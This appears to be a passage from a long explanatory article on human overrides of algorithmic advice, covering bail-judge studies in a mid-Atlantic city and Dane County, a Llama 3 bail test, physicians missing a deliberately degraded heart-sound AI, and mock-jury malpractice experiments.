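1. They took all defendants at or below some risk score, such as everyone whom the algorithm recommended releasing. For each judge, they plotted the share of this group that she released against the misconduct rate among those she released. They then drew a straight line through the 62 points and extended it to a release rate of 100%. A judge who released the whole group would have no missing outcomes, so the line's height at 100% estimates the misconduct rate for the whole group.
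2. They repeated this for nine score cutoffs, which would release between 69% and 100% of defendants. The estimated misconduct rate rose from 11.5% at the strictest cutoff to 14.7% for all defendants. Joining these estimates gave the algorithm's rate at every release rate in between.
3. They subtracted the algorithm's rate from each judge's rate and corrected for luck, which matters most for judges with few cases.

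The correction raises the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm from 76% to 90%. Chance makes judges' results vary more than their true skill does, so without the correction some judges who are slightly worse than the algorithm appear to be better. The correction assumes that true differences between judges follow a bell curve, but another method that doesn't assume this gave 92%.

### Most judges did worse than the algorithm

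At the same release rate, misconduct was 2.4 percentage points higher on average under the judges than it would have been under the algorithm (standard error 0.5). That is roughly 750 more released defendants who committed misconduct over the whole period. By the accuracy formula, the judges made the right decision for about 71% of defendants, and the algorithm for 75%.

An estimated 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and 10% did better. Nearly 70% did no better at avoiding misconduct than if they had released the same number of people at random.

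The 2.4-point and nearly 70% figures come from the 2023 working paper. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025) again reported in the published version, in the *Review of Economic Studies*, that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better, and that most judges made overrides that were no better than random.

The judges appear to have done worse than if they had chosen at random whom to release. Random release would have produced the average misconduct rate for all defendants, an estimated 14.7%, but the rate among those the judges released was 15.9%. If both figures are right, the jailed defendants were safer on average than the released ones, and only about 9% of those jailed would have committed misconduct if released.

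The estimate is also about 9% for people whom judges detained against the recommendation. At that rate, about 37% of all overrides were right. The rate would have to be a third for half of them to be right. But the estimate is sensitive to error in the 14.7%, whose standard error of one percentage point becomes about six points for the people in jail.

Angelova and colleagues point out that releasing everyone would have lowered the misconduct rate. The number of people who committed misconduct would still have risen, from about 5,000 to 5,600, because more people would have been free to commit it.

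Every judge saw the recommendations, so these results don't show how the judges would have decided without them. A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, could address that question.

### Which results depend on the assumptions

The method needs the straight lines to give the right answer at a release rate of 100%, and it needs judges to share the legal aim of reducing misconduct. Angelova and colleagues repeated the analysis in many ways to test both assumptions:

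| Version of the analysis | Judges worse than the algorithm | Judges worse than random |
|---|---|---|
| Main result | 90% | 69% |
| Curved lines instead of straight ones | 98% | 92% |
| No adjustment for shift and time | 97% | 41% |
| Missed court dates only | 76% | 20% |
| New arrests only | 89% | 84% |
| New arrests for violence only | 94% | 92% |
| Misconduct weighted by its cost to society | 91% | 80% |
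| Defendants with a felony charge | 78% | 14% |
| Defendants without a felony charge | 80% | 80% |

Most judges do worse than the algorithm in every version. The share who do worse than random release varies much more, from 14% to 92%. That share depends on a single estimate, the misconduct rate for all defendants. Judges released the high-risk group only about half the time, so the line has to be extrapolated a long way to include that group in the estimate.

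The comparison with the algorithm relies more on lower-risk defendants, and some judges released nearly all of them. Angelova and colleagues also extended each line only as far as the most lenient judge and made worst-case assumptions about everyone beyond that point. Even then, 87% of judges did worse than the algorithm.

Judges' aims are harder to test. Even more judges did worse than the algorithm when only violent arrests counted. The results therefore don't support the explanation that judges looked unskilled because they cared about violence but not missed court dates, while the measure counted both equally. Racial fairness doesn't explain the results either. About two thirds of judges produced larger gaps than the algorithm between the release rates of white and non-white defendants with the same risk of misconduct, and the more accurate judges tended to have smaller gaps.

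Judges may have other aims that the law doesn't allow. In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI in courts, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) note that judges may also weigh deterrence and retribution. They conclude that comparing judges with algorithms is difficult and has given mixed results.

Angelova and colleagues checked for such aims by repeating the comparison within groups of defendants of similar race, age, education or seriousness of charge. In each group, at least 74% of judges did worse than the algorithm. The checks don't cover family or work, so a judge who knowingly released riskier defendants because they had small children to look after would still count as bad at prediction.

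Fear of blame can also affect decisions. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* studied bail judges who received recommendations in some cases but not others. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40%. An earlier draft of the paper suggests that recommendations protect judges from blame if a release goes wrong.

If fear of blame makes a judge stricter with everyone, comparing her with the algorithm at the same release rate removes that effect. Her fear would distort the comparison only if it were greater for some defendants than for others who pose the same risk. Elections may have this effect. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote. Their behavior returned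 to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct hardly changed.

### The better judges overrode just as often

To find out what good judges do differently, Angelova and colleagues split the 62 judges into two groups. The 43 in the weaker group were at least 90% likely to be worse than the algorithm. The other 19 formed the stronger group, though some of them were probably worse than the algorithm too.

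The stronger group's misconduct rate was 1.5 points below the algorithm's on average, and the weaker group's was 3.5 points above it. These figures exaggerate the gap somewhat, because the researchers used the same cases to choose the groups and to measure them. But the differences weren't just luck, since judges who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second half, with a correlation of 0.64 after adjustment for noise.

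The two groups of judges overrode the algorithm at similar rates and at similar risk scores. When the recommendation changed from release to detain, release rates fell by 16 percentage points in the stronger group and 13 in the weaker one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Among defendants with the same score, both groups also gave similar weight to the facts the algorithm used. For example, they were about equally reluctant to release people on probation or parole.

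Judges who overrode the algorithm more often tended to have slightly more defendant misconduct relative to it, but this could be chance, and override rates explained only 6% of the variation between judges. A judge's override rate is therefore a weak indicator of her skill. In a study of hiring managers, by contrast, those who made more exceptions ended up with worse hires.

Judges' experience, sex, race, party, law degrees and past work as prosecutors didn't reliably predict their skill either. Former police officers did worse than other judges. The gap between misconduct under their decisions and under the algorithm's was about 2.5 points larger. Angelova and colleagues suggest that police work may train people to decide quickly without considering alternatives, but they didn't test this.

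### Useful facts and distracting ones

If both groups used the facts available to the algorithm in the same way, the difference between them probably lay in how they used other information. To test this, Angelova and colleagues trained a model to predict each group's release decisions from those facts alone. The predicted decisions would have led to almost the same misconduct rate for both groups, slightly higher than the algorithm's. The stronger judges' real decisions led to a misconduct rate 1.7 points lower than their predicted ones, while the weaker judges' led to a rate 2.8 points higher.

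This suggests that the stronger judges had private information and used it well. But the researchers had sorted judges by their misconduct rates, so some of this pattern would appear even if the unexplained part were pure luck. Adding the other facts in the judges' reports to the model explained very little of the gap. Judges usually decide from those reports, so it isn't clear what else the stronger ones had noticed.

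Some differences in whom the judges released may help explain why the weaker ones did worse. They were more reluctant than the stronger judges to release people with an out-of-state address, which according to the researchers is only weakly related to risk. They were more willing to release people charged with violence against an adult and people about whom a pretrial officer had noted a specific concern, though both the charge and the concern predict misconduct.

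Among the 28 judges who answered a survey, those in the stronger group put more weight on mental health, drug use and financial resources, and less on race, when setting money bail. With so few judges, these differences are uncertain.

Other research also suggests that bail judges often rely on facts missing from the data. In *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for simple rules that would reproduce the decisions of 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas. For between 2% and 33% of each magistrate's cases, no good rule matched the magistrate's decision. The researchers read a sample of those case files, and every one contained a record error, charges from outside the county or a detail that the data left out.

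Using facts missing from the data doesn't necessarily improve a decision, though, and Manchanda and colleagues didn't measure outcomes. They also found that magistrates matched their own earlier decisions in 76% of similar cases but matched each other's in only about 55%, so the decisions depend at least partly on the individual magistrate.

Recent events can also distract judges. Angelova and colleagues studied judges who had just heard the case of someone arrested for a homicide or another serious violent crime while awaiting trial. Usually a different judge had released that person, and the case had almost no information about the next defendants. Yet over the following four shifts, the judges' release rate was 5.4 percentage points lower. Most of the additional people they detained were defendants the algorithm recommended releasing.

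The release rate fell by 5.6 points in the weaker group and did not fall in the stronger one, although this difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.064). The rate fell by 10 points for non-white defendants and barely changed for white defendants. Misconduct among released defendants did not detectably fall, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a benefit.

Some of the stronger judges' success may have come from treatment and supervision that helped defendants avoid misconduct after release, rather than from better predictions about whom to release. These judges were 9 percentage points more likely than the others to require drug or alcohol treatment and 13 points more likely to order supervision, while the weaker judges set money bail more often.

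### Why a judge may never learn that the algorithm is better

*Is Your Machine Better Than You?* (de Véricourt and Gurkan, 2023) uses a mathematical model to show why a judge whose overrides do more harm than good may never notice and start making fewer of them.

Their example is a physician who gets a machine's advice on whether to take biopsies. She doesn't know whether she or the machine is the better judge, and she revises her opinion when a biopsy shows whether the machine was right. If the machine recommends a biopsy and she decides against it, she doesn't find out, and her opinion stays the same. She won't order a biopsy just to test the machine, because the decision matters too much for the patient.

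Under some conditions, the physician never settles whether the machine is better than she is, so she keeps using it and overruling it. Under others, she may wrongly conclude that it is better. Persistent overriding therefore need not come from a dislike of algorithms, which ESMT Berlin (2023), the business school where both researchers work, gives as the usual explanation.

Releasing a defendant is like taking a biopsy, because only then can anyone observe the outcome. In the mid-Atlantic city, 55% of overrides jailed someone the algorithm would have released, so nobody could learn from them whether the algorithm had been right. In the rest, judges released people whom the algorithm recommended detaining, and 71% of those people committed no misconduct. Releasing the same number of people in order of predicted risk, lowest first, might have led to even less misconduct, but a judge who saw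 only the 71% could easily take it as proof of her skill.

A judge can't tell from her own cases alone whether her overrides raise misconduct, because the method Angelova and colleagues used depends on what happened to defendants whom other judges released. Even with records from the whole city, their estimates for most individual judges were too imprecise to show whether the judge did better than the algorithm.

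They suggest giving judges regular feedback about released defendants who went on to commit misconduct. This could help judges recognise real signs of risk, but they would never learn about the people they had jailed unnecessarily.

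## Bail in Dane County: a judge who did better than the recommendation

The randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, tested whether seeing a recommendation improved a judge's bail decisions. A computer calculated a recommendation in every case, but the judge saw it in only about half, chosen at random. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) used the trial to compare three ways of deciding: the judge alone, the judge with the recommendation, and the recommendation alone.

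At a first court appearance, the judge chooses between a signature bond, which requires no payment, and cash bail, which the arrestee must deposit to get out of jail. The choice doesn't fully determine who is released. Some people pay the bail, and some with signature bonds stay in jail because immigration or other authorities have asked the jail to hold them.

The tool, called the Public Safety Assessment, uses a person's age and nine facts about their criminal history. It gives separate scores from 1 to 6 for the risks of missing court and committing a new crime, plus a yes-or-no warning about violent crime. A second formula combines these scores with local considerations, such as the county's resources and its tolerance for risk, to recommend a signature bond or cash bail.

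The analysis covers 1,891 first-arrest cases. These are interim data, with about 40% of the trial's cases and half of the planned follow-up. Ben-Michael and colleagues present the results as an illustration of their method.

### How often the judge disagreed

| Recommendation | Judge's decision | Judge didn't see the recommendation (943 cases) | Judge saw it (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | Signature bond | 510 (54.1%) | 543 (57.3%) |
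| Signature bond | Cash bail | 89 (9.4%) | 70 (7.4%) |
| Cash bail | Signature bond | 195 (20.7%) | 162 (17.1%) |
| Cash bail | Cash bail | 149 (15.8%) | 173 (18.2%) |

The judge's decision differed from the recommendation in 30.1% of cases when the judge had not seen it and in 24.5% when the judge had, a drop of 5.6 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 9.7). The judge set cash bail in about a quarter of cases either way, so seeing the recommendation changed which defendants had to pay cash bail more than it changed how many did.

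The judge overrode 48% of the cash-bail recommendations and 11% of the signature-bond recommendations. In the mid-Atlantic city, judges overrode 54% of recommendations to detain and 12% of recommendations to release. These rates are similar, but the studies reach different conclusions about whether the overrides helped.

### How randomisation reveals the change in errors

Ben-Michael and colleagues count two kinds of error. A miss is a signature bond followed by a new crime. Unneeded cash bail is cash bail for someone who would have committed no new crime on a signature bond. These definitions don't depend on whether cash bail prevents crime, so cash bail counts as the correct decision even for someone who would commit a new crime with or without it.

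Researchers can count the misses but not the cases of unneeded cash bail, because they can't observe how people who got cash bail would have behaved on a signature bond. Randomisation still allows a comparison of the judge's decisions with and without the recommendation.

Let *q* be the share of arrestees who would commit no new crime on a signature bond. Since chance decided which cases came with a recommendation, *q* should be the same in both groups. The judge gives each of these people either a signature bond or cash bail. Let *s* be the share of all cases in which such a person gets a signature bond, and *f* the share in which such a person gets cash bail. With 0 for the judge alone and 1 for the judge with the recommendation,

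***s*₀ + *f*₀ = *q* = *s*₁ + *f*₁, so *f*₁ − *f*₀ = *s*₀ − *s*₁.**

The unknown *q* cancels, and *s* is simply the share of cases with a signature bond and no new crime afterwards, which the records show. If *m* is the share of cases that end in a miss, then

**change in all errors = (*m*₁ − *m*₀) + (*s*₀ − *s*₁).**

Suppose each group has 1,000 cases, and 550 people get signature bonds and commit no new crime without the recommendation, compared with 530 with it. Then 20 more people must have received unneeded cash bail with the recommendation, whether each group has 700 or 800 harmless people.

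The cancellation requires that showing the judge the recommendation affects an arrestee's behaviour only through the judge's decision. It would fail if the judge told arrestees their scores and they acted differently as a result. The researchers also assume that seeing recommendations in earlier cases doesn't affect the judge's later decisions. To make this more plausible, they used only first arrests.

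### No detectable gain from showing the recommendation

Shin, in *Replication Codes for Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, gives estimates and standard errors for new crimes, which imply these intervals:

| Type of error | Change when the judge saw the recommendation (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Misses | +1.8 | −1.8 to +5.4 |
| Unneeded cash bail | +2.4 | −1.9 to +6.7 |
| All errors | +4.2 | −2.8 to +11.2 |

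If anything, the judge made more errors with the recommendation, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Ben-Michael and colleagues describe the error rate as unchanged, which is too strong because the interval includes both a small improvement and a substantial deterioration. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues calculate in *Supporting Information for Does AI help humans make better decisions?* that a trial with 2,000 cases would detect a true five-point difference only 30% of the time.

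They also looked separately at cases with each recommendation and found no significant evidence that seeing it helped the judge choose better overrides. This analysis compares the judge's decisions with and without the recommendation, so it doesn't show how many of the overrides were right.

Evidence from other places is mixed. The supporting information describes four before-and-after studies of reforms that introduced this tool or a similar one. Two found more releases without payment and no matching change in missed court dates or new crimes. One found fewer of both, and another found that missed court dates eventually rose. Other changes during the same periods could explain any of these results.

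### Why the recommendation alone can only be bounded

No group in the trial had its bail decided by the tool, so we have to work out what would have happened if the judge had accepted every recommendation. This comparison depends only on the cases where the judge departed from the recommendation.

When the judge gave a signature bond against a cash-bail recommendation, the records show whether a new crime followed. Let *h* be the share of cases in which it didn't, so the judge was right, and *g* the share in which it did, so the tool was right. When the judge set cash bail against a signature-bond recommendation, the outcome is missing. Let *u* be the share of these cases, and *x* the unknown part of *u* in which the person would have committed a new crime. Then

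**errors of the recommendation alone − errors of the judge = *h* − *g* − *u* + 2*x*.**

Since *x* can be anything from 0 to *u*, the difference has a range of 2*u*. For the judge alone, *u* is 9.4% of cases, so the range is almost 19 points. Randomisation should make people with signature-bond recommendations similar in both groups, so the outcomes seen in one group limit what *x* can be in the other. Using this information and adjusting for the features of each case shrinks the range to about 12 points.

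Here are Shin's estimates for new crimes, with the upper ends for all errors added up from the two rows above them:

| Errors of the recommendation alone, compared with: | Judge alone (points) | Judge with recommendation (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Misses | −4.0 to +2.0 | −5.8 to +0.2 |
| Unneeded cash bail | +6.7 to +12.7 | +4.2 to +10.2 |
| All errors | +2.7 to +14.7 | −1.6 to +10.4 |

These ranges account only for the missing outcomes, and including sampling error would widen them. The clearest result is that the tool alone would produce more unneeded cash bail than the judge did. That difference is statistically significant, while the difference in misses generally isn't. The tool's total error rate for new crimes is significantly higher than the judge's only among non-white arrestees.

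To tell whether overriding raised accuracy, we need to compare the recommendations alone with the decisions of the judge who saw them. On that comparison, overriding may have lowered accuracy slightly or raised it by as much as ten percentage points. Since the judge overrode 24.5% of recommendations, between about 47% and 71% of the overrides were right, before allowing for sampling error. For the mid-Atlantic judges, the estimated share of overrides that were right was about 37%.

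The bounds also imply that roughly 60% of the overrides of cash-bail recommendations were right, so these overrides probably raised accuracy. Much less is known about the 70 people who got cash bail against the recommendation. If only a quarter of them would have committed a new crime, about the rate for all arrestees in the data, the decisions to give them cash bail would have cancelled most or all of the gain in accuracy.

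A longer follow-up could also make the tool look better. Some people who seemed harmless halfway through the planned period may have committed a new crime later, and cash bail would then count as the correct decision for them.

### Weighting the two errors

Let *v* be how bad unneeded cash bail is compared with a miss. The tool's weighted error minus that of the judge alone is then between −4.0 + 6.7*v* and 2.0 + 12.7*v*. If *v* is more than about 0.6, the whole range is above zero, which means the tool does worse than the judge. The upper limit is above zero for any *v*, so no choice of weight would show that the tool is better.

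Ben-Michael and colleagues find that, allowing for sampling error, the judge alone is preferable if unneeded cash bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a miss. Below that ratio, the comparison is inconclusive. They tried ratios from 0.01 to 100 and never found the tool preferable.

An earlier version of the paper (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) also reports results for other outcomes. For missed court dates, the judge alone is preferable if unneeded cash bail is at least 1.63 times as bad as a missed date. For violent crime the threshold is 0.35, so the judge comes out ahead even if a violent crime is almost three times as bad as unneeded cash bail. But only about 5% of cases involved a new violent crime, so nearly all cash bail counts as unneeded by this measure, and whoever sets less of it has a large advantage.

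Never setting cash bail would avoid all unneeded cash bail. According to the supporting information, this rule is preferable to the judge alone if unneeded cash bail is more than about twice as bad as a miss. For new crimes, the judge is therefore clearly better than the tool only at weights close to those at which releasing everyone without payment would be even better.

### A language model in place of the tool

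The method can evaluate any decision rule that uses the recorded facts. Ben-Michael and colleagues used it to evaluate Llama 3, an older open-source language model from Meta. They gave the model the facts the tool uses, told it to act as a judge in Dane County, and asked it to choose between release and cash bail.

Llama 3 would have set unneeded cash bail much more often than the judge did, both overall and in every racial and gender group studied. Its total error rate was also higher, but how often it failed to set cash bail when it was needed generally didn't differ significantly from the judge's rate.

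The model's instructions were to set cash bail if the risks were "too high", but they didn't define "too high" or give a target rate. The result may therefore be due more to a strict reading of the instructions than to an inability to tell who is risky. It also comes from one prompt and one model, which is far less capable than current models.

The researchers then looked for the combinations of scores at which a judge should follow the tool. They required strong evidence before replacing the judge's decision. Under the resulting rule, the judge follows the tool only when the two main risk scores are relatively high and the violence warning is present. This reduced the worst-case estimate of the error rate by only 0.4 percentage points.

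### How a strict threshold makes overrides useful

The Dane County study compares the judge's decisions with the tool's actual recommendations, whereas the mid-Atlantic study compared judges with the algorithm at the same release rate. The Dane County result therefore also depends on the threshold, the level of risk at which the tool recommends cash bail. The tool recommended cash bail in 36% of cases, while the judge set it in about 25%.

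A tool can rank people well and still have a badly placed threshold. Suppose it sorts 1,000 arrestees into three groups:

- 650 people at low risk, of whom 100 would commit a new crime
- 100 people at medium risk, of whom 30 would
- 250 people at high risk, of whom 130 would

The tool recommends cash bail for the medium-risk and high-risk groups. If both errors are equally bad, this is too strict for the medium-risk group, because 70 of its 100 people are harmless. A judge also sets cash bail for 250 people, but chooses them slightly less well than the tool would.

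| Decision rule | Cash bail | Misses | Unneeded cash bail | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool's recommendation | 350 | 100 | 190 | 290 |
| Tool with a higher threshold | 250 | 130 | 120 | 250 |
| Judge | 250 | 140 | 130 | 270 |

The judge makes 20 fewer errors than the recommendation, so her overrides raise accuracy. But she makes 20 more errors than the tool would at her release rate. A study like the one in Dane County would correctly find that her overrides helped, and a study like the one in the mid-Atlantic city would correctly find that she was worse than the algorithm. The county could do better than both the judge and the current recommendation by raising the tool's threshold.

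The right threshold depends on how bad each kind of error is. The Dane County formula includes the county's tolerance for risk, so officials may have accepted more unneeded cash bail to prevent more crimes. If so, a lenient judge disagrees with their policy, and counting both errors equally favours her view over theirs.

### What a threshold can't explain

The judge's more lenient threshold explains only part of the disagreement in Dane County. If the judge had ranked people as the tool did and had only been more lenient, every override would have replaced cash bail with a signature bond. Of the 232 overrides, 162 did so, but 70 replaced a signature bond with cash bail. Greater leniency accounts for the difference of 92. The other 140 overrides amount to 70 swaps, in which the judge gave a signature bond to one person the tool recommended for cash bail and set cash bail for another it recommended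 for a signature bond.

Those swaps improved decisions only if the judge ranked people by risk better than the algorithm did. The trial can't show whether that happened, because the outcome is missing for one person in every swap. The method from the mid-Atlantic city wouldn't help either, because it needs many judges with different release rates, and Ben-Michael and colleagues say the same judge made the decisions with and without the recommendation.

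The judge may have had useful information that the tool doesn't use. For example, judges may have a police officer's affidavit about the arrest and may hear from a defence lawyer about the person's family and job, according to a set of slides about the trial, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Imai, 2025). But the trial didn't vary what the judge knew, so it can't show whether this information improved the overrides.

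The two studies also measured different things. The Dane County study counted a decision as cash bail even if the person paid it and went home, whereas the mid-Atlantic study counted that person as released. The main Dane County results cover only new crimes, while the mid-Atlantic study combined new arrests with missed court dates. The tools, local populations and court procedures may also have differed in ways that matter.

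The judge in Dane County may also have been unusually good. In the mid-Atlantic city, an estimated 10% of judges did better than the algorithm even at the same release rate, so finding one judge who ranked people better than the tool would be consistent with those results.

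## Heart sounds: physicians who did not override a failing AI

In most of the studies so far, the AI was as accurate at the end as at the beginning. Over years of use, however, a software fault or a change in the patients can make an AI less reliable, and its users should then override it more often. A randomised study published in *npj Digital Medicine* in November 2026 tested whether physicians would notice such a decline.

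*A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) summarises a study in which 48 physicians classified heart sounds with an AI's help. The researchers lowered the AI's reliability in steps from 90% to 60%, 50% and finally 0%, and the physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%. In the last stage, the researchers deliberately mismatched the sounds and the visual cues, but the physicians still didn't reliably override the AI.

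### How the right policy changes as the AI gets worse

The break-even ratio falls quickly as an AI becomes less accurate. The table shows the effect in a yes-or-no task. The last column is for someone who, like the loan officer in the first example, overrides 45% of wrong predictions and 20% of correct ones.

| AI accuracy | Break-even ratio | Accuracy if she follows everything | Accuracy if she overrides everything | Accuracy with the loan officer's habits |
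|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 | 90% | 10% | 76.5% |
| 60% | 1.5 | 60% | 40% | 66% |
| 50% | 1 | 50% | 50% | 62.5% |
| 0% | 0 | 0% | 100% | 45% |

Her overrides lower accuracy by 13.5 points with the 90% AI, but the same habits raise it by 6 points with the 60% AI, because her ratio of 2.25 is then above break-even. At 50% the AI is no better than a coin toss, so any ability to spot its errors helps.

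If a physician knows that an AI is 0% accurate on a yes-or-no task, she should override every prediction, including those she agrees with. The AI is then as useful to her as one that is always right. Few real faults would lower accuracy to 0%, which would take something like swapped labels. A broken system is more likely to end up near 50%.

The physicians' accuracy also limits how often they can have agreed with the AI. If the task was yes-or-no and the 81% comes from the stage where the AI was 90% accurate, then by the accuracy equation the physicians agreed with 71% to 91% of its predictions, and at most about a third of their overrides were right. In the last stage, they could be correct only by overriding the AI, so their 58% accuracy means they followed at most 42% of its predictions.

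They therefore overrode the AI much more often at the end, though still too rarely. As with the hotline staff, this doesn't show that they noticed the errors, because anyone who relies partly on their own judgment will disagree more often with a worse AI.

### Few physicians noticed

Six of the 48 physicians (12.5%) volunteered that the AI had got worse, and 18 (37.5%) said so when the researchers asked directly. The sample is small, but the upper end of the 95% interval for the second figure is only about 50%.

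Without feedback, a physician can judge an AI mainly by how often it disagrees with her. If she is right 75% of the time in a yes-or-no task and her errors are independent of the AI's, she will disagree with a 90% accurate AI in 6 of 20 cases on average, and with a 60% accurate AI in 9. She could easily miss that difference, or blame herself for it. She would disagree with an AI that is always wrong in 15 of 20 cases.

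A less skilled physician can barely tell from her disagreements with an AI whether it is failing. If she is right 55% of the time, she disagrees with an AI that is right 90% of the time in 46% of cases, and with one that is always wrong in 55%.

According to Neely, the researchers favour monitoring by organisations, which can see patterns across thousands of decisions. If an AI's accuracy drops from 90% to 80%, a physician with 20 cases would encounter two extra errors, while a hospital with 2,000 would encounter 200. To detect the drop, the hospital still has to find out the true diagnosis for some of those cases.

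### Judging first didn't help

One group of physicians formed their own view before they saw the AI's answer, an approach researchers call cognitive forcing. This didn't improve performance. In the last stage, the group was right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for the group that saw the AI's answer first.

Physicians could end up with 52% accuracy without deferring to the AI unusually often. In a yes-or-no task, an AI that is always wrong contradicts every correct first answer and confirms every wrong one. If people keep the answers it confirms, their final accuracy is their initial accuracy multiplied by the share of correct answers they keep. In the ten datasets, that share averaged 80%, so physicians who were right 65% of the time at first would finish at 52%.

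By the same reasoning, if the AI always fails, physicians who judge first can at best preserve their own accuracy. Judging first also differs from getting an independent second judgment, because the same physician makes the final decision after seeing the AI's answer.

None of this explains why the other group did better, which might be due to chance. If each group had 24 physicians whose scores had a standard deviation of 20 points, the 95% margin of error on the gap between groups would be about 11 points. With a standard deviation of 25 points, it would be about 14, which is larger than the observed gap of 13. The study does not support judging first, and it is only weak evidence that judging first does harm.

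The researchers call their findings initial evidence. The experiment covered one diagnostic skill, and 38% of the participants were still in training. Experienced cardiologists might notice more of the AI's errors. The mismatched cues could also have made the last recordings harder to classify, so the AI's wrong answers may not explain the whole fall in accuracy.

The AI's failure was also far more abrupt than most real ones. That should have made it easier to notice, but physicians in a hospital would have more time to spot a failure and might learn what happened to their patients.

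### When patients' recoveries contradicted the AI

In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) told physicians the patient's outcome after every decision, but most still didn't realize that the AI's classifications were wrong.

Two online experiments included 105 and 118 physicians, who had an average of 13 and 11 years of experience respectively. Each physician saw 60 imaginary patients with an invented disease and decided whether to give each one a drug that was still in development. An AI had labelled half the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as less sensitive. The labels were meaningless because both groups responded identically.

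After the last patient, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The correct rating was the recovery rate with the drug minus the rate without it.

| | Experiment 1: drug works | Experiment 2: drug is useless |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Recovery without the drug | 20% | 70% |
| "Highly sensitive" patients treated | 89% | 78% |
| "Less sensitive" patients treated | 56% | 37% |
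| Rated effectiveness, "highly sensitive" | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Rated effectiveness, "less sensitive" | 51.0 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating for both groups | 50 | 0 |

The AI labeled patients but did not recommend whether to treat them, so these treatment rates are not override rates. A less sensitive patient might still benefit from the drug. But the label did harm in the first experiment, where the average physician left about 13 "less sensitive" patients untreated. About 7 more of them would have recovered with the drug.

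The physicians' choices also made the label look right. At the average treatment rates in the first experiment, about 65% of "highly sensitive" patients recovered, compared with 48% of the others, only because more of the "highly sensitive" patients got the drug. To see the error, a physician had to compare treated patients who had the label with treated patients who didn't.

Even that comparison was limited by the small number of patients. The average physician treated about 27 in one group and 17 in the other, and with so few, recovery rates can differ by up to 28 percentage points by chance. So a physician who began by trusting the label couldn't have ruled out a moderate difference between the groups.

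Physicians in the second experiment rated a useless drug as moderately effective or better, even though they had enough untreated patients for comparison. The average physician left about 25 patients untreated and saw about 18 of them recover. Vinas and colleagues cite earlier research showing that people tend to overestimate how well a treatment works when both treatment and recovery are common. In both experiments, the ratings for "highly sensitive" patients were close to 70, the percentage of treated patients who recovered, so many physicians may have ignored the untreated patients.

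At the end of the first experiment, the physicians rated the AI's reliability at 3.65 out of 5 on average. Neither this rating nor their general attitude to AI significantly predicted how often they gave the drug.

The physicians may have had good reason to defer to the AI, because the disease was unfamiliar, nobody told them whether the AI had passed any tests, and medical training encourages doctors to follow established classifications. Vinas and colleagues accept that they can't fully separate sensible deference from bias. But sensible deference explains the physicians' treatment choices better than it explains their ratings, because they had seen enough recoveries to know that the second drug wasn't very effective.

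### Jurors blame doctors more for disagreeing with an AI

A physician who suspects an error may still have a reason to go along with the AI. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes research in *NEJM AI* led by Michael Bernstein of Brown University. More than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors in two imaginary malpractice cases, in which a radiologist had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer.

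Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports that, in the brain bleed case, just over 56% of participants sided with the patient when the scenario didn't mention an AI, 50% when the AI had also missed the bleed, and 72.9% when the AI had found it. The radiologist missed the bleed each time. In the lung cancer case, 78.7% sided with the patient when the AI had found the cancer.

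Participants assigned less blame when they learned about the AI's errors. When the AI had also missed the bleed, learning how often its all-clears were wrong reduced the share of participants siding with the patient from a half to a third.

An override draws this kind of blame only when it is wrong. Dismissing a false alarm spares the patient a test and does not lead to a lawsuit. But if a radiologist dismisses a correct flag, the patient's lawyer can use the flag against her. In this experiment, she was about 1.3 times as likely to lose the case as a radiologist who missed the bleed without an AI.

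In the earlier example of an AI that screens 1,000 cases, the break-even ratio for dismissing a flag was 8.9 if a miss was ten times as bad as a false alarm. If fear of a lawsuit made a radiologist weigh such a miss 1.3 times as heavily, her break-even ratio would rise to about 11.6. She would accept more false alarms and order more tests, which Bernstein calls "defensive medicine". That could improve decisions if she had been dismissing too many flags. But the pressure to agree with the AI doesn't ease when the AI gets worse, unless somebody notices that it has.

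*Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* was a follow-up with 282 participants in which the AI again found a brain bleed that the radiologist missed. About 75% of participants sided with the patient if the radiologist had read the scan only once, after seeing the AI's answer, compared with 53% if she had also read it beforehand. Judging first could therefore protect radiologists from lawsuits even if, as in the heart-sound study, it doesn't make them more accurate.

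Grayson Baird, who worked on both mock-jury studies, points out in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that when radiologists are afraid to disagree with AI, patients also suffer, through anxiety and further tests.

### The same treatment, with and without the AI's support

Legal scholars had feared the opposite problem, that malpractice law would discourage doctors from following an AI when it departs from standard care. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, tested this on 2,000 US adults. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment with 1,202 US adults, adding 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. In German malpractice cases, court-appointed experts have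 more influence than lay jurors.

Participants read about a cancer patient harmed by a chemotherapy dose. An AI had recommended either the standard dose or a nonstandard one, and the doctor had either accepted or rejected its advice. Participants rated how reasonable the doctor's decision was from 1 to 7.

All three groups rated doctors as more reasonable when they accepted standard advice than when they rejected it. They gave doctors similar ratings for accepting and rejecting nonstandard advice. But a doctor who rejects standard advice also departs from standard care, so the lower ratings could reflect the rejection, the departure, or both.

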